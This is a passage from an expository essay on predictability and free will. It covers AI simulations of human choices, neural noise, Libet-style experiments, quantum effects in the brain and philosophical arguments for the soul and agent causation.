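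Centaur also worked on some tasks that were not in its training data. It was trained on a game in which people fly spaceships to planets in search of treasure, and it predicted choices in a version with magic carpets better than a specialised model did. Its advantage was even larger in a gambling task with three options, although none of its training experiments had exactly three. When the researchers had Centaur play a gambling game by itself, feeding its own choices back in, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people.

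Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, and they regard the model as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises the inference that a model which reproduces people's behaviour shares the mechanisms behind it. This criticism seems right, because Centaur is given a participant's earlier choices and might continue a pattern without doing anything like what the participant did to produce it. The brain scans are only slight evidence of shared mechanisms, since two systems can carry similar information and process it very differently. Centaur is better evidence that a machine can behave as people do in these experiments than that it works by the same kind of process.

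It also says little about particular people. The training data left out participants' ages, personalities and incomes, and came mostly from rich Western countries.

### Simulating particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried to predict how individuals would answer questions. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions, for about two hours each. For each person, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to answer questions as that person would. The participants also answered the same questions themselves, twice, two weeks apart.

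The simulations matched 69 per cent of people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81 per cent of their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's best-known result, that the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves.

A revised version from November 2026 uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5 and allows a more informative comparison. The simple guess in this table is the most common answer for the survey and the average for the other two tasks.

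| Task | Simple guess | Simulation from interview | Same people two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers matched | 59.3% | 69.4% | 79.5% |
| Average error on personality traits (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Average error in games with real money (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Always guessing the most common answer to each survey question would be about 75 per cent as accurate as people are when they answer the same questions again. Using the interviews, the simulations closed half of the remaining gap. That is impressive, although some answers were easy to find. The interviews directly contained the answer to about one question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten.

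The interviews did not help in the games, which involved decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger. Park and colleagues attribute this to the simulated people behaving too much like the money-maximising agents of economic theory. They also suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

### The noise ceiling

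People's inconsistency limits how accurately anyone can forecast their answers, a limit researchers call the noise ceiling. In the revised study, 20.5 per cent of people's survey answers changed within two weeks. A forecaster who makes one forecast for both occasions must be wrong at least once about every answer that changed. Even if she is right about all the others, her average accuracy can't exceed 100 − (20.5 ÷ 2), or about 90 per cent.

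This is higher than the 79.5 per cent rate at which people repeated themselves. Tom's example shows why. He has the same drink on two randomly chosen mornings only 68 per cent of the time, but a forecaster who always predicts tea is right 80 per cent of the time. Self-consistency is therefore a useful benchmark but not a strict upper limit on accuracy, and a simulation could in principle score above 100 per cent on the scale that Park and colleagues used.

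The name "noise ceiling" is also misleading, because a changed answer need not be noise. Suppose Ruth says that most people can be trusted, and then someone steals her bicycle. Two weeks later she says that you can't be too careful. The theft may have changed her mind, in which case a forecaster who knew about it might have got both answers right. She may also have ticked the wrong box, or chance in her brain may have tipped a close decision. A retest can't distinguish between these causes.

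Some of the apparent noise in people's choices can be predicted from what happened earlier in the session. Binz and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling for two experiments on choices about money, and their model, Centaur, did substantially better than the ceiling in both. Centaur used the context of each choice, which the standard estimate ignores. When the researchers made it predict each response separately, its performance fell to roughly half of the ceiling.

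### Digital twins

Companies now sell simulations of real people, often called digital twins, as a replacement for surveys. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building them, from 2,058 Americans who each answered 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) gives the twins' average accuracy as 71.7 per cent, or about 88 per cent of people's own consistency when they answer the same questions twice, although the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

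A larger test was much less flattering. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited people from the same dataset to take part in 19 new studies, and compared their answers with those of their twins on 164 measures. An answer one step away from the truth on a seven-point scale counted as 83 per cent accurate, so even bad guesses scored fairly well:

- Random answers were 62.9 per cent accurate.
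- A language model that knew nothing about the person was 73.4 per cent accurate.
- A model that knew 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, was 74.6 per cent accurate.
- The full twin, with all 500 answers, was 74.8 per cent accurate, which was not significantly better than demographics alone.

The twins did better at ranking people, such as predicting who would be more willing to share a news story. On this measure, the average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, against 0.15 for demographics alone, and both are weak. The twins were not much use for estimating averages either. On a typical question, asking ten real people would have given about as good an estimate of the average answer.

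Park and colleagues got more encouraging results in 2026. When they gave the model a person's interview and survey answers, its answers matched hers 73 per cent of the time and matched those of a simulation given no information about her 64 per cent of the time. When the model had only demographic facts, its answers matched the simulation's more often than hers. The newer model may explain some of the difference between the two studies, but the questions may too, because many of Park's survey questions covered topics that had come up in the interviews, while Peng's studies deliberately presented people with new situations.

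More detailed information about people does not always improve predictions of their behaviour. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found that interviews improved predictions of people's reactions to advertisements, compared with demographics alone. But richer interviews, in which an AI asked follow-up questions, showed no clear advantage over a fixed list of questions.

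### Predicting how lives turn out

Forecasts of what will happen to people over several years have been even less accurate. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 research teams detailed data from a study that had followed families since a child's birth. The teams tried to predict six outcomes, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than a simple benchmark model's.

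The errors depended much more on which family the teams were predicting than on which technique they used. Better techniques would therefore probably not have helped much, and the missing information may not have been in the data. But these errors are little evidence of how minds work, because whether a family loses its home depends on landlords, employers and illness as well as on its own choices. A forecaster could understand the parents perfectly and still make the wrong prediction.

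### What forecasts can show about the causes of behaviour

Accurate forecasts do not show that determinism is true. If Tom's choice of drink each morning were a matter of real chance, with a 0.999 probability of tea, someone who always forecast tea would have a 69 per cent chance of being right every day for a year. A soul with settled tastes could be just as predictable.

Failed forecasts do not show that chance or a soul is involved either. The forecaster may know too little about the person's state, or may have missed a rule as hard to spot as Ruth's use of the digits of π. The forecaster's mistakes would look the same whether they came from chance in the brain or from the whims of a soul. Researchers need evidence from inside the brain to tell these explanations apart.

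Successful forecasts can, however, refute particular claims about chance. Suppose someone notices that Tom has coffee when his alarm goes off before six, and uses this to forecast his drink correctly on 95 per cent of mornings. Then the claim that nothing could change the odds of 80 to 20 was false, and at least some of what looked like chance followed a rule. Centaur's forecasts did something similar when they beat the estimated noise ceiling. A failed forecast cannot prove that such a claim is true, because someone may always find a better forecast.

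Predicting a person and behaving like him are different tasks for a machine. A machine can predict Tom's morning drink as accurately as possible by forecasting tea every day, but it would not behave like him if it drank tea every day, because he sometimes doesn't.

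## Does the brain add chance of its own?

Nerve cells, or neurons, signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When an experimenter shows an animal the same picture twenty times, a neuron in its visual cortex usually produces twenty slightly different series of spikes. If some of this variation comes from real chance and is large enough to affect the muscles, choices like Ruth's are partly random.

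### From single molecules to networks

Some of the variation starts in ion channels, the proteins in a neuron's membrane that open to let charged atoms through. Heat keeps the surrounding molecules jostling, so the channels open and close at irregular moments. A thick nerve fibre has so many channels that the irregularities average out. In a very thin one, a single channel opening by chance can set off a spike without an incoming signal. Fibres thinner than about 0.1 micrometres would produce so many false spikes that they would be useless, and animals' thinnest nerve fibres are about that width.

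Synapses, the junctions between neurons, are a larger source. When a spike arrives, a synapse may release a packet of chemical transmitter or do nothing. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* puts the average probability of release in the central nervous system between 0.2 and 0.8, with experiments on living animals pointing to the low end. Suppose ten spikes reach a neuron at once through ten synapses, each with an independent 0.2 probability of release. On average two synapses release transmitter, but about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107) none does. With more synapses, the total varies less relative to its average. For 1,000 such synapses the average is 200, and the total falls between about 175 and 225 95 per cent of the time. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding*, a modelling study of a common type of neuron in the cortex, ranks synapses ahead of ion channels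 as a source of unpredictability.

The same neuron can be reliable or unreliable depending on its input. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, took slices of rat cortex, blocked the synapses with drugs and repeatedly injected the same current into a neuron. When the current was steady for 0.9 seconds, the standard deviation of spike timing was only about 0.6 milliseconds for the first spike but 31 milliseconds for the last. They then added rapid fluctuations like those a neuron receives in a living brain, identical each time. With this input, the spikes lined up across repetitions throughout the recording, often to within a millisecond.

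A steady current slowly raises the neuron's voltage to the level that triggers a spike, so a tiny disturbance can shift the spike by several milliseconds, and these errors add up from one spike to the next. A sudden jump in the current pushes the voltage past that level quickly, so a disturbance has little time to shift the spike. The experiment shows that neurons can turn their input into spikes very precisely. It does not show that the input itself is reliable, because Mainen and Sejnowski had blocked the synapses.

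Neurons also excite one another, so a small disturbance can spread. London and colleagues estimated in 2010 that one extra spike from a neuron in a rat's cortex causes about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* describes a detailed computer simulation of a piece of rat cortex. Random transmitter release quickly made runs with the same starting point diverge, but even a weak signal from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses, briefly made the timing of spikes similar across runs again.

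### Chance, chaos and unmeasured causes

Neuroscientists call this variation noise, whatever its source. It may come from fundamental chance, from causes that nobody has measured, or from deterministic chaos, in which strict rules magnify tiny differences into large ones.

*The Transcendental Character of Determinism* (Suppes, 1993) illustrates chaos with a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops anything in front of the decimal point. Starting from 0.37, the rule gives 0.74, 0.48, 0.96, 0.92 and so on. Each number determines the next exactly, but any error in the starting number doubles at every step. Someone who knows the starting number to one part in a million can forecast about 20 steps ahead, and measuring it a thousand times more precisely adds only ten more.

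Experimenters can look for unmeasured causes by recording additional factors, such as an animal's alertness, and checking whether they can then forecast its neurons' spikes more accurately. In simple cases they can also detect chaos, because similar states of a chaotic system develop alike at first and then diverge, so short-term forecasts succeed while long-term ones fail. As with forecasts of behaviour, though, a failed forecast does not prove that fundamental chance is involved. These sources of unpredictability can also combine, because chaos magnifies small differences, including those caused by random events.

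Even the heat that jostles ion channels may not be a source of real chance. In classical physics, the molecules follow strict laws, and their motion looks random only because there are too many of them to track. In quantum physics, though, as most physicists understand it, some of this motion involves real chance.

Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, tethered fruit flies in featureless white surroundings and recorded their attempts to turn, looking for structure in how the flies moved without stimuli. They found a fractal pattern rather than simple random noise. The mix of short and long gaps between turns looked similar over short and long periods. They concluded that the flies' brains start these turns themselves, through circuits very sensitive to small differences.

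This is strong evidence against the idea that a fly only responds to its surroundings and that anything else it does is random error. It is not evidence against chance, because the circuits could be magnifying random events in ion channels. The flies' behaviour also doesn't show whether the cause is chaos or chance with a more complicated pattern.

### Mistakes that look like noise

A bad way of combining information can make behaviour much more variable, even if the method follows strict rules. *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a politician whose true approval rating is 60 per cent every week. She hires two polling companies, one that asks 900 people and one that asks 100. If she weights their results nine to one, the standard deviation of her estimate is about 1.5 percentage points. If she doesn't know the sample sizes and weights the results equally,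 it is about 2.6. The polls are the same in both cases, so the extra variation comes entirely from her method.

Beck and colleagues found a much larger effect in a simulated visual task. Two units had to judge the tilt of a striped pattern containing a little noise. One used the best possible filter, and the other used one designed for stripes of a different width. The second unit's responses varied 54 times as much. In a simulated network that combined sight and sound, adding neurons averaged away their independent noise but couldn't make up for giving too much weight to the less reliable sense. Since brains have many neurons and often face problems too hard to solve perfectly, Beck and colleagues argue that poor inference causes most of the variability in complex tasks.

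Poor inference, however, makes responses vary only if its input varies. If there had been no noise in the striped patterns, both units would have given the same response every time. The variation in the input may come from chance in the brain or from the world, as when the birds in a flock fly in slightly different directions. The argument therefore reduces how much chance in the brain is needed to explain behaviour, but doesn't show that there is none.

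Experiments on people support part of this account. Drugowitsch Lab (2016) describes a study in which Wyart, Drugowitsch and colleagues found that inference, rather than sensing or selecting an action, was the main source of variability in people's choices. But they attributed about two-thirds of the resulting errors to imprecise mental calculation and the rest to systematic mistakes, which gives noise a larger role than Beck and colleagues suggest. Drugowitsch Lab (2020) later reported that behaviour can also vary because of wrong assumptions rather than noise in neurons.

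Learning may add noise too. Suppose Ruth rates a café at 50 points, has a coffee there worth 80, and moves her rating halfway towards the new evidence. Her new rating should be 50 + 0.5 × (80 − 50) = 65, but an imprecise brain might make it 61 or 70. In experiments published in 2019, Charles Findling's group measured this kind of error by fitting such a model to people's choices. These errors accounted for most of the occasions when people passed over the option they should have rated highest. Researchers had usually explained those choices as deliberate exploration. Activity in part of the frontal cortex and pupil dilation both helped to predict the size of the errors.

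This noise may be useful. *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making* (Findling and Wyart, 2024) reports that moderate noise helped artificial neural networks cope with uncertain conditions without extra training. Ordinary computers generate such noise pseudo-randomly, so the benefit does not depend on real chance.

### How noise can tip a choice

Psychologists often model a decision as a running total that moves about until it reaches a threshold. If *x* is the total, the model is

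*dx* = *v dt* + *σ dW*.

In each short time *dt*, the total moves by *v dt*, where the drift *v* measures how strongly the circumstances favour one option. It also moves by a random amount *σ dW*, where *dW* has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √*dt*, and *σ* sets the size of the noise. Suppose Ruth's total starts at 0 each morning. She takes coffee if it reaches +*a* and tea if it reaches −*a*. Her probability of taking coffee is then

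*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*va*/*σ*²)),

and her average decision time is (*a*/*v*) × (2*P* − 1). The table shows some examples, with time in seconds.

| Drift *v* | Noise *σ* | Threshold *a* | Probability of coffee | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 1 | 1 | 70% | 0.9 |
| 0.84 | 1 | 1 | 84% | 0.8 |
| 0.42 | 1 | 2 | 84% | 3.3 |
| 0.42 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 2.4 |

Without noise, Ruth would never choose tea, and she would take longer to choose coffee. A higher threshold gives the drift more time to outweigh the noise, but slows her down. Researchers can test the model because the same few numbers have to fit both what people choose and how long they take.

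A good fit would not show that real chance is involved, because the term *dW* could equally stand for chaos or unmeasured causes, and researchers usually simulate it with pseudo-random numbers.

### Libet's experiment

Accumulator models like this one suggest a new interpretation of a famous experiment on the timing of decisions. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked volunteers to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a dot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. The volunteers then reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before voluntary movements. It began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the volunteers reported feeling the urge, on average,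 only about 200 milliseconds before it.

Libet concluded that the brain starts preparing an action before the person is aware of deciding to act. He thought that people could still consciously veto the action in the time left. His conclusion relies on volunteers being able to tell when they felt the urge to act, which Banks and Isham (2009) questioned in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*. They played a tone just after people pressed a button, and the longer they delayed the tone, the later people said they had decided to press it.

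Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) challenged a different assumption in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*. Libet had treated the start of the readiness potential as the start of a decision to move. Schurger and colleagues added a leak to the accumulator equation:

*dx* = (*I* − *kx*) *dt* + *σ dW*.

Here the instruction to move at some point adds a weak input *I*, while the leak *kx* pulls the total back down. The total hovers below a single threshold until noise carries it over. On this reading, the brain commits to moving only when the total crosses the threshold, shortly before the movement and close to the time when people report the urge.

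The slow build-up then results largely from how researchers analyse the recordings. The readiness potential is too faint to see clearly in a single trial, so they line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Suppose thousands of people toss coins, gaining a point for heads and losing one for tails. If a statistician picks out the people who reach +10 and averages their scores over the preceding tosses, the average will climb towards 10, even though every toss was random.

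Schurger and colleagues tested this by interrupting volunteers with clicks at unpredictable times and asking them to press a button as fast as they could. Before the fastest presses, the brain signal had already drifted toward a readiness potential, as expected if the total happened to be near the threshold when the click came. In 2024 Gavenas and colleagues showed that a simulated network of spiking neurons can produce such slow drifts by itself, starting about two seconds before it crosses a threshold. They also found, in recordings from human neurons, a pattern that their model predicted.

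These results undermine the inference that an early readiness potential reflects an early decision. They do not rule out early decisions, since different models can produce similar average curves. Libet's and Schurger's results are also compatible with both determinism and real chance, because either could produce the drifts.

### Predicting choices from brain activity

Brain activity that revealed a choice well before the person made it would be better evidence of an early decision than the readiness potential. *Unconscious Determinants of Free Decisions in the Human Brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) describes brain scans of 14 people who pressed a left or right button whenever they liked. The researchers could predict the button from activity in two brain regions up to about seven seconds before the person was aware of deciding, but they were right only about 60 per cent of the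 time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If the two buttons are equally likely, predictions this accurate reduce the entropy of each choice only from 1 bit to about 0.97.

The scans may have picked up a bias rather than a decision. In *How Predictable Are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?* (2012), Lages and Jaworska showed that people's previous button presses could predict the next one about as well as the scans did. Shannon's guessing machine used the same kind of habit to predict people's choices in the 1950s.

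Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) got much higher accuracy by recording from single neurons in 12 people with electrodes implanted in their brains to treat epilepsy. *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex Predicts Volition* reports that 256 neurons were enough to detect a coming decision to move with more than 80 per cent accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the patients said they were aware of it. Chance was again 50 per cent. But the task was to tell activity shortly before a decision from activity earlier in the same trial, which is easier than detecting from a continuous recording when someone is about to move.

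In these experiments, people had no reason to choose one option over another. For *Neural Precursors of Decisions That Matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues asked people to choose between two charities. In some trials, the choice decided which charity might get $1,000. In others, both would get $500 whatever the person chose. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before those that mattered. Ruth's choice of a drink may therefore resemble Libet's experiment more closely than her choice of a career does. Noise could still enter her important decisions through her memories or her assessment of the reasons.

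More recent work suggests that the feeling of intending to move may come when the motor cortex becomes active. In 2025, Noel and colleagues published a study in *PLOS Biology* of a person with paralysed limbs who could move a hand through an implant that read signals from the motor cortex and stimulated the muscles. Motor cortex activity coincided with when the participant reported first intending to move, and the two varied together from trial to trial. Because the study had only one participant, it can't establish whether the same is true of other people.

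### Do quantum events matter?

If the brain contains fundamental chance, it most likely comes from quantum physics. In the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, the laws fix only the probability of an event, such as a radioactive atom decaying in the next hour. But David Bohm's interpretation makes the same predictions with deterministic laws, so quantum physics may not involve fundamental chance.

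Max Tegmark (2000) argued in *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* that the brain can't work as a quantum computer. Such a computer needs superpositions, states that combine several alternatives, and contact with the surroundings quickly destroys the interference between those alternatives, a process called decoherence. Tegmark estimated that decoherence in the brain would take between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. The processes that matter for thought take at least a thousandth of a second, which is ten billion times his highest estimate.

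Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński (2002) replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* that Tegmark had used the wrong assumptions for microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells that feature in Roger Penrose's theory of consciousness. They calculated that quantum states in the tubes would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. This is still too short, so they suggested that structures around the tubes might shield these states and make them last longer.

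Recent experiments have found evidence of quantum effects in microtubules but have not shown that these effects affect when neurons fire. *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (Babcock et al., 2024) reported evidence that molecules in microtubules can emit light collectively, a quantum effect, at room temperature. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan et al., 2024) found that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under anaesthetic, but the drug could have worked through ordinary chemistry.

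Tegmark's argument doesn't rule out quantum chance. Decoherence stops the alternatives from interfering, but on the usual interpretation, which one occurs is still random. A Geiger counter can't maintain a superposition for a useful length of time, yet it clicks at random. The brain could respond to random quantum events in the same way, without being a quantum computer.

The clearest case of such amplification is in the eye, where a single photon (a particle of light) can trigger a response in a light-sensitive cell. In *Direct Detection of a Single Photon by Humans* (2016), Tinsley and colleagues asked people in the dark which of two intervals had contained a photon. Participants were right about 52 per cent of the time overall, barely above chance, but 60 per cent when they were most confident. If that result holds up, one quantum event can sometimes change what a person says.

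Most quantum events in the brain probably cancel out, as the random releases at a thousand synapses largely do. But a network that turns one extra spike into dozens could magnify an occasional event, especially when someone is close to undecided. It would be surprising if quantum chance never affected what people do. Nobody knows whether it tips one of Ruth's choices a week or one in a lifetime. (Whether a soul could act through such events is a separate matter.)

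### Could any observation settle the question?

Suppes argued that for some systems, no observation could show whether they follow strict rules or chance. He relied on the mathematician Donald Ornstein's proof that a deterministic model and a stochastic one can fit certain processes equally well, however many observations anyone makes.

The doubling rule shows how this is possible. Suppose an observer sees only "left" when the number is below one half and "right" when it is not. If the starting number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the results have the same probabilities as tosses of a fair coin. An uneven version of the rule gives Ruth's odds. Let *x* be a hidden number in her brain. If *x* is below 0.7, she has coffee, and the next day's number is *x*/0.7. Otherwise she has tea, and the next day's number is (*x* − 0.7)/0.3. Starting from 0.5, she has coffee, tea, coffee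 and coffee. Over many mornings, nobody who saw only her drinks could tell this rule from independent draws with a 0.7 probability of coffee.

Measuring the hidden number with a better instrument would not settle the matter. Suppose the instrument reads the number's first three binary digits. The doubling rule moves every digit one place to the left, so 101 is always followed by 010 or 011, each half of the time. The observer can't tell whether the new last digit was already there, too small to detect, or whether chance has just produced it. With an instrument that reads twenty digits, the observer can't tell where the twenty-first came from.

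Ornstein's theorem extends this to more realistic systems. Suppes's simplest example is a billiard ball on a table with a rounded obstacle. For any margin of error, however small, some random process stays within that margin of the ball's actual state, except with a probability smaller than the margin. Suppes also describes a low-mass particle that moves back and forth between two orbiting bodies under Newton's laws. For any random sequence of heads and tails, some starting position and speed make the times between the particle's crossings encode that sequence.

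Any stochastic process has a deterministic equivalent, but in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent*, Werndl (2009) calls the general method for building one a cheat, because it writes the entire future into the starting state and then reads it out one step at a time. Some deterministic systems that scientists use don't need this trick to match, at every level of precision, a Markov process, in which the odds of the next state depend only on the present one. Independent coin tosses can't match these systems at every level, because a precise enough observer would see that each state limits what comes next. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (2013) extends the analysis to systems that change continuously.

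Werndl also criticises Suppes for understating the theorem. Simpler results already show that scientists can often choose between a deterministic and a stochastic model. Ornstein's work adds that a standard kind of random process can match some deterministic systems however closely anyone observes them.

Suppes concluded that universal determinism and universal indeterminism both go beyond any possible evidence. In *Voluntary Motion, Biological Computation, and Free Will* (1994), he added that we can see that animals act on purpose without choosing between the two. Someone walking to a shop constantly corrects her path, and in practice we can predict her destination much better from her goal than from the laws of physics. Whether acting on purpose is enough for free will, and whether chance would help, are further questions.

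Nobody has proved that the brain meets the theorem's conditions, and Suppes acknowledged that the theorem does not cover quantum phenomena. Even when two models make the same predictions, one can be better supported than the other. Newton's laws explain billiard balls, falling stones and the orbits of planets, which is a good reason to prefer them to a random process designed to fit one billiard table. Similarly, a well-tested theory of the molecules in neurons could favour chance or strict rules in Ruth's brain, even if her behaviour fitted both equally well.

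## What would an immaterial agent have to do in the brain?

An immaterial agent can control a body only by changing what happens inside it. Ruth's hand moves when signals from her brain reach her muscles, so if her soul moves her hand towards the tea, something must happen in her brain that would not have happened without the soul. Interactionist dualism is the view that a non-physical mind and a physical body affect each other.

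### Why believe in a soul?

Descartes argued in his *Meditations* (1641) that the mind thinks and takes up no space, while the body takes up space and does not think. He could imagine dividing his body, but he could find no parts in his mind. In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), he wrote that mind and body interact in the pineal gland, a small organ deep in the brain. Most other parts of the brain come in pairs, and he thought a mind that has one thought at a time needed a single organ. In his account, the soul moves the arm by tilting the gland, which redirects the animal spirits.

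The anatomy was wrong, but dualists still argue from the unity of the mind. When Ruth sees the red tin, hears the kettle and feels the cold floor, she has one experience with several parts. William James observed in 1890 that if twelve people each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody is aware of the whole sentence, however closely they stand together. Neurons seem to be in the same position. Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, adds that a part of a physical system can exist unchanged outside that system, whereas a thought can't exist without the person who thinks it.

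Brains combine information. Søvik (2022), in *Mind*, describes experiments in which people feel an object while looking at a similar but bigger one, and report a size in between. This kind of combination can explain why Ruth can talk about the tin and the kettle in one sentence. It is less clear whether this also explains why she has one experience rather than several. A soul without parts doesn't obviously explain that either, since it would still have to unite the tin, the kettle and the floor in one experience.

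Menuge also argues from reasoning. A student who has followed the proof that "if P then Q" and "P" together guarantee "Q" will keep believing it however many bad arguments she reads, because she understands why it is true. Truths of logic have no location, so Menuge doubts that they could affect a physical system. But it is no easier to see how they could affect a soul. A simple circuit can also check the rule by testing all four combinations of true and false for P and Q. Menuge would say that the circuit doesn't understand what it is doing, but then the argument depends on whether understanding is physical, which was the original question.

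Richard Swinburne, probably the best-known living defender of the soul, relies more on personal identity. Suppose surgeons put the left half of Ruth's brain into one body and the right half into another, and both patients wake up with her memories. They are two people, so they can't both be Ruth. Swinburne argues that someone could know everything about both patients' atoms and thoughts without knowing which of them, if either, was her. He concludes that there is a further fact, about where her soul went. Derek Parfit thought that the question might have no answer, just as there may be no answer to which half of a divided club is the original. Even if Swinburne is right, the argument shows only that Ruth has a soul, not that the soul makes her choices.

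The experience of deciding is more relevant to that. It seems to Ruth that she picks the tea herself, rather than watching her desires determine her choice. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that people get the idea of a cause from experiencing their own power to make things happen. But as Minsky's account of the self-model showed, people might have this experience whether or not they have souls.

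Christian scholars disagree about dualism. According to Clarke (2020), Catholic and Orthodox scholars, such as Swinburne, tend to favour it, but most Protestant neurobiologists and philosophers reject it.

### Agent causation

Philosophers who think free will requires indeterminism disagree about which kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* divides their theories into three groups: those that rely on uncaused events, those that rely on events that earlier events cause but don't determine, and those that rely on events caused by agents. Reid was an early defender of the third kind, agent causation, in which the person, rather than anything earlier in the person, causes an event.

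Chisholm reached the same view by elimination in *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964). If a man is responsible for shooting someone, he could have refrained. If a hypnotist had made him fire, the shot would not have been up to him, and Chisholm thought the same was true if the man's own beliefs and desires had made him fire, unless he was responsible for having them. But if nothing caused the shot, nobody was responsible for it. So at least one event in the action must have a cause that is not an event, and the only candidate is the man.

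Chisholm took an example from Aristotle, in which a man's hand moves a staff and the staff moves a stone. The man's muscles move his hand, and events in his brain cause the muscles to contract. Chisholm supposed that this chain starts with a brain event caused by the man and not by another event, and so he called each of us "a prime mover unmoved". The man need not know about this brain event, just as someone who picks up a staff moves particles of air without knowing it.

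Chisholm's argument leaves out the possibility that earlier events cause an action without guaranteeing it, a point made in lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame. A bad night's sleep, for example, makes drinking coffee likely but not certain. To complete the argument, Chisholm would have to show that this kind of causation isn't enough for freedom, as the philosopher Timothy O'Connor has tried to do.

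Chisholm was more worried about what it means for the man to cause the brain event. If the man did something else to bring it about, that would be another event that needed a cause. So he did nothing else to cause it, and the only difference between his causing it and its just happening is that he caused it. Chisholm admitted that this might not satisfy everyone, but said that causation between events is just as mysterious. It is equally hard, he argued, to say what "the flood caused the dam to break" adds to "the flood came and then the dam broke".

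This defence only partly succeeds. Engineers can compare dams that meet floods with dams that don't, but nobody can make the same comparison for Ruth, because she is present whether she has tea or coffee that morning. C. D. Broad raised a related objection in the 1930s. If the cause of an event is a person who was there all along, and not any change in her, it is hard to see why the event happened at 8:03 rather than 8:02. Agent-causalists usually answer that Ruth's reasons at 8:03 made tea an option for her then.

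None of this requires a soul. Chisholm wrote of "the agent, whatever he may be", and in 1978 he suggested that a person might be a microscopic piece of matter in the brain. In *Persons and Causes* (2000), O'Connor treats people as living bodies whose organisation gives the whole person a power that the parts lack. Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), attributes a similar power to many animals. On her view, the animal as a whole settles what its body will do at the moment it acts.

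These philosophers don't have to explain how something outside space can affect a brain, but they face much the same question about evidence as dualists do. If Ruth as a whole determines how an event in her brain turns out, the laws governing her neurons must leave the outcome open.

### The mechanism of Beck and Eccles

The most detailed proposal for how a mind could affect a brain came from John Eccles, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on nerve cells, and the physicist Friedrich Beck. They published it in 1992. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* and an essay called *The Eccles-Beck Approach* explain how it works:

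1. A spike reaches the end of a nerve fibre, where a grid of about fifty tiny packets of transmitter lies next to the synapse. Usually the spike fails to release any.
2. Release needs a trigger. In Beck's model, the trigger behaves like a particle less than ten times as heavy as an electron, held back by an energy barrier. Quantum mechanics gives it some probability of tunnelling through the barrier without having the energy to get over it.
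3. This takes about a trillionth of a second at most. Other processes in the cell take at least a thousand times longer, so Beck and Eccles treat the trigger separately from them.
4. The quantum state then collapses to one of two outcomes, release or no release. The model gives release a probability between 0 and 0.7, depending on the conditions, which fits what experimenters observe.
5. When Ruth intends to reach for the tea, her intention briefly raises this probability.
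6. The same thing happens at many synapses at once. Eccles thought that each elementary unit of experience, which he called a psychon, was linked to its own structure in the cortex, which he called a dendron and which has a large number of synapses.

At the 1,000 synapses in the earlier example, raising the probability of release from 0.2 to 0.25 would increase the average number of releases from 200 to 250. That is well outside the usual range and could make neurons fire that otherwise would not.

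The proposal is attractive because both outcomes are already physically possible, so the mind only has to make one of them more likely, without pushing anything. In an earlier paper, *Do Mental Events Cause Neural Events Analogously to the Probability Fields*, Eccles compared the mind's influence to the probability fields of quantum mechanics, which "carry neither mass nor energy".

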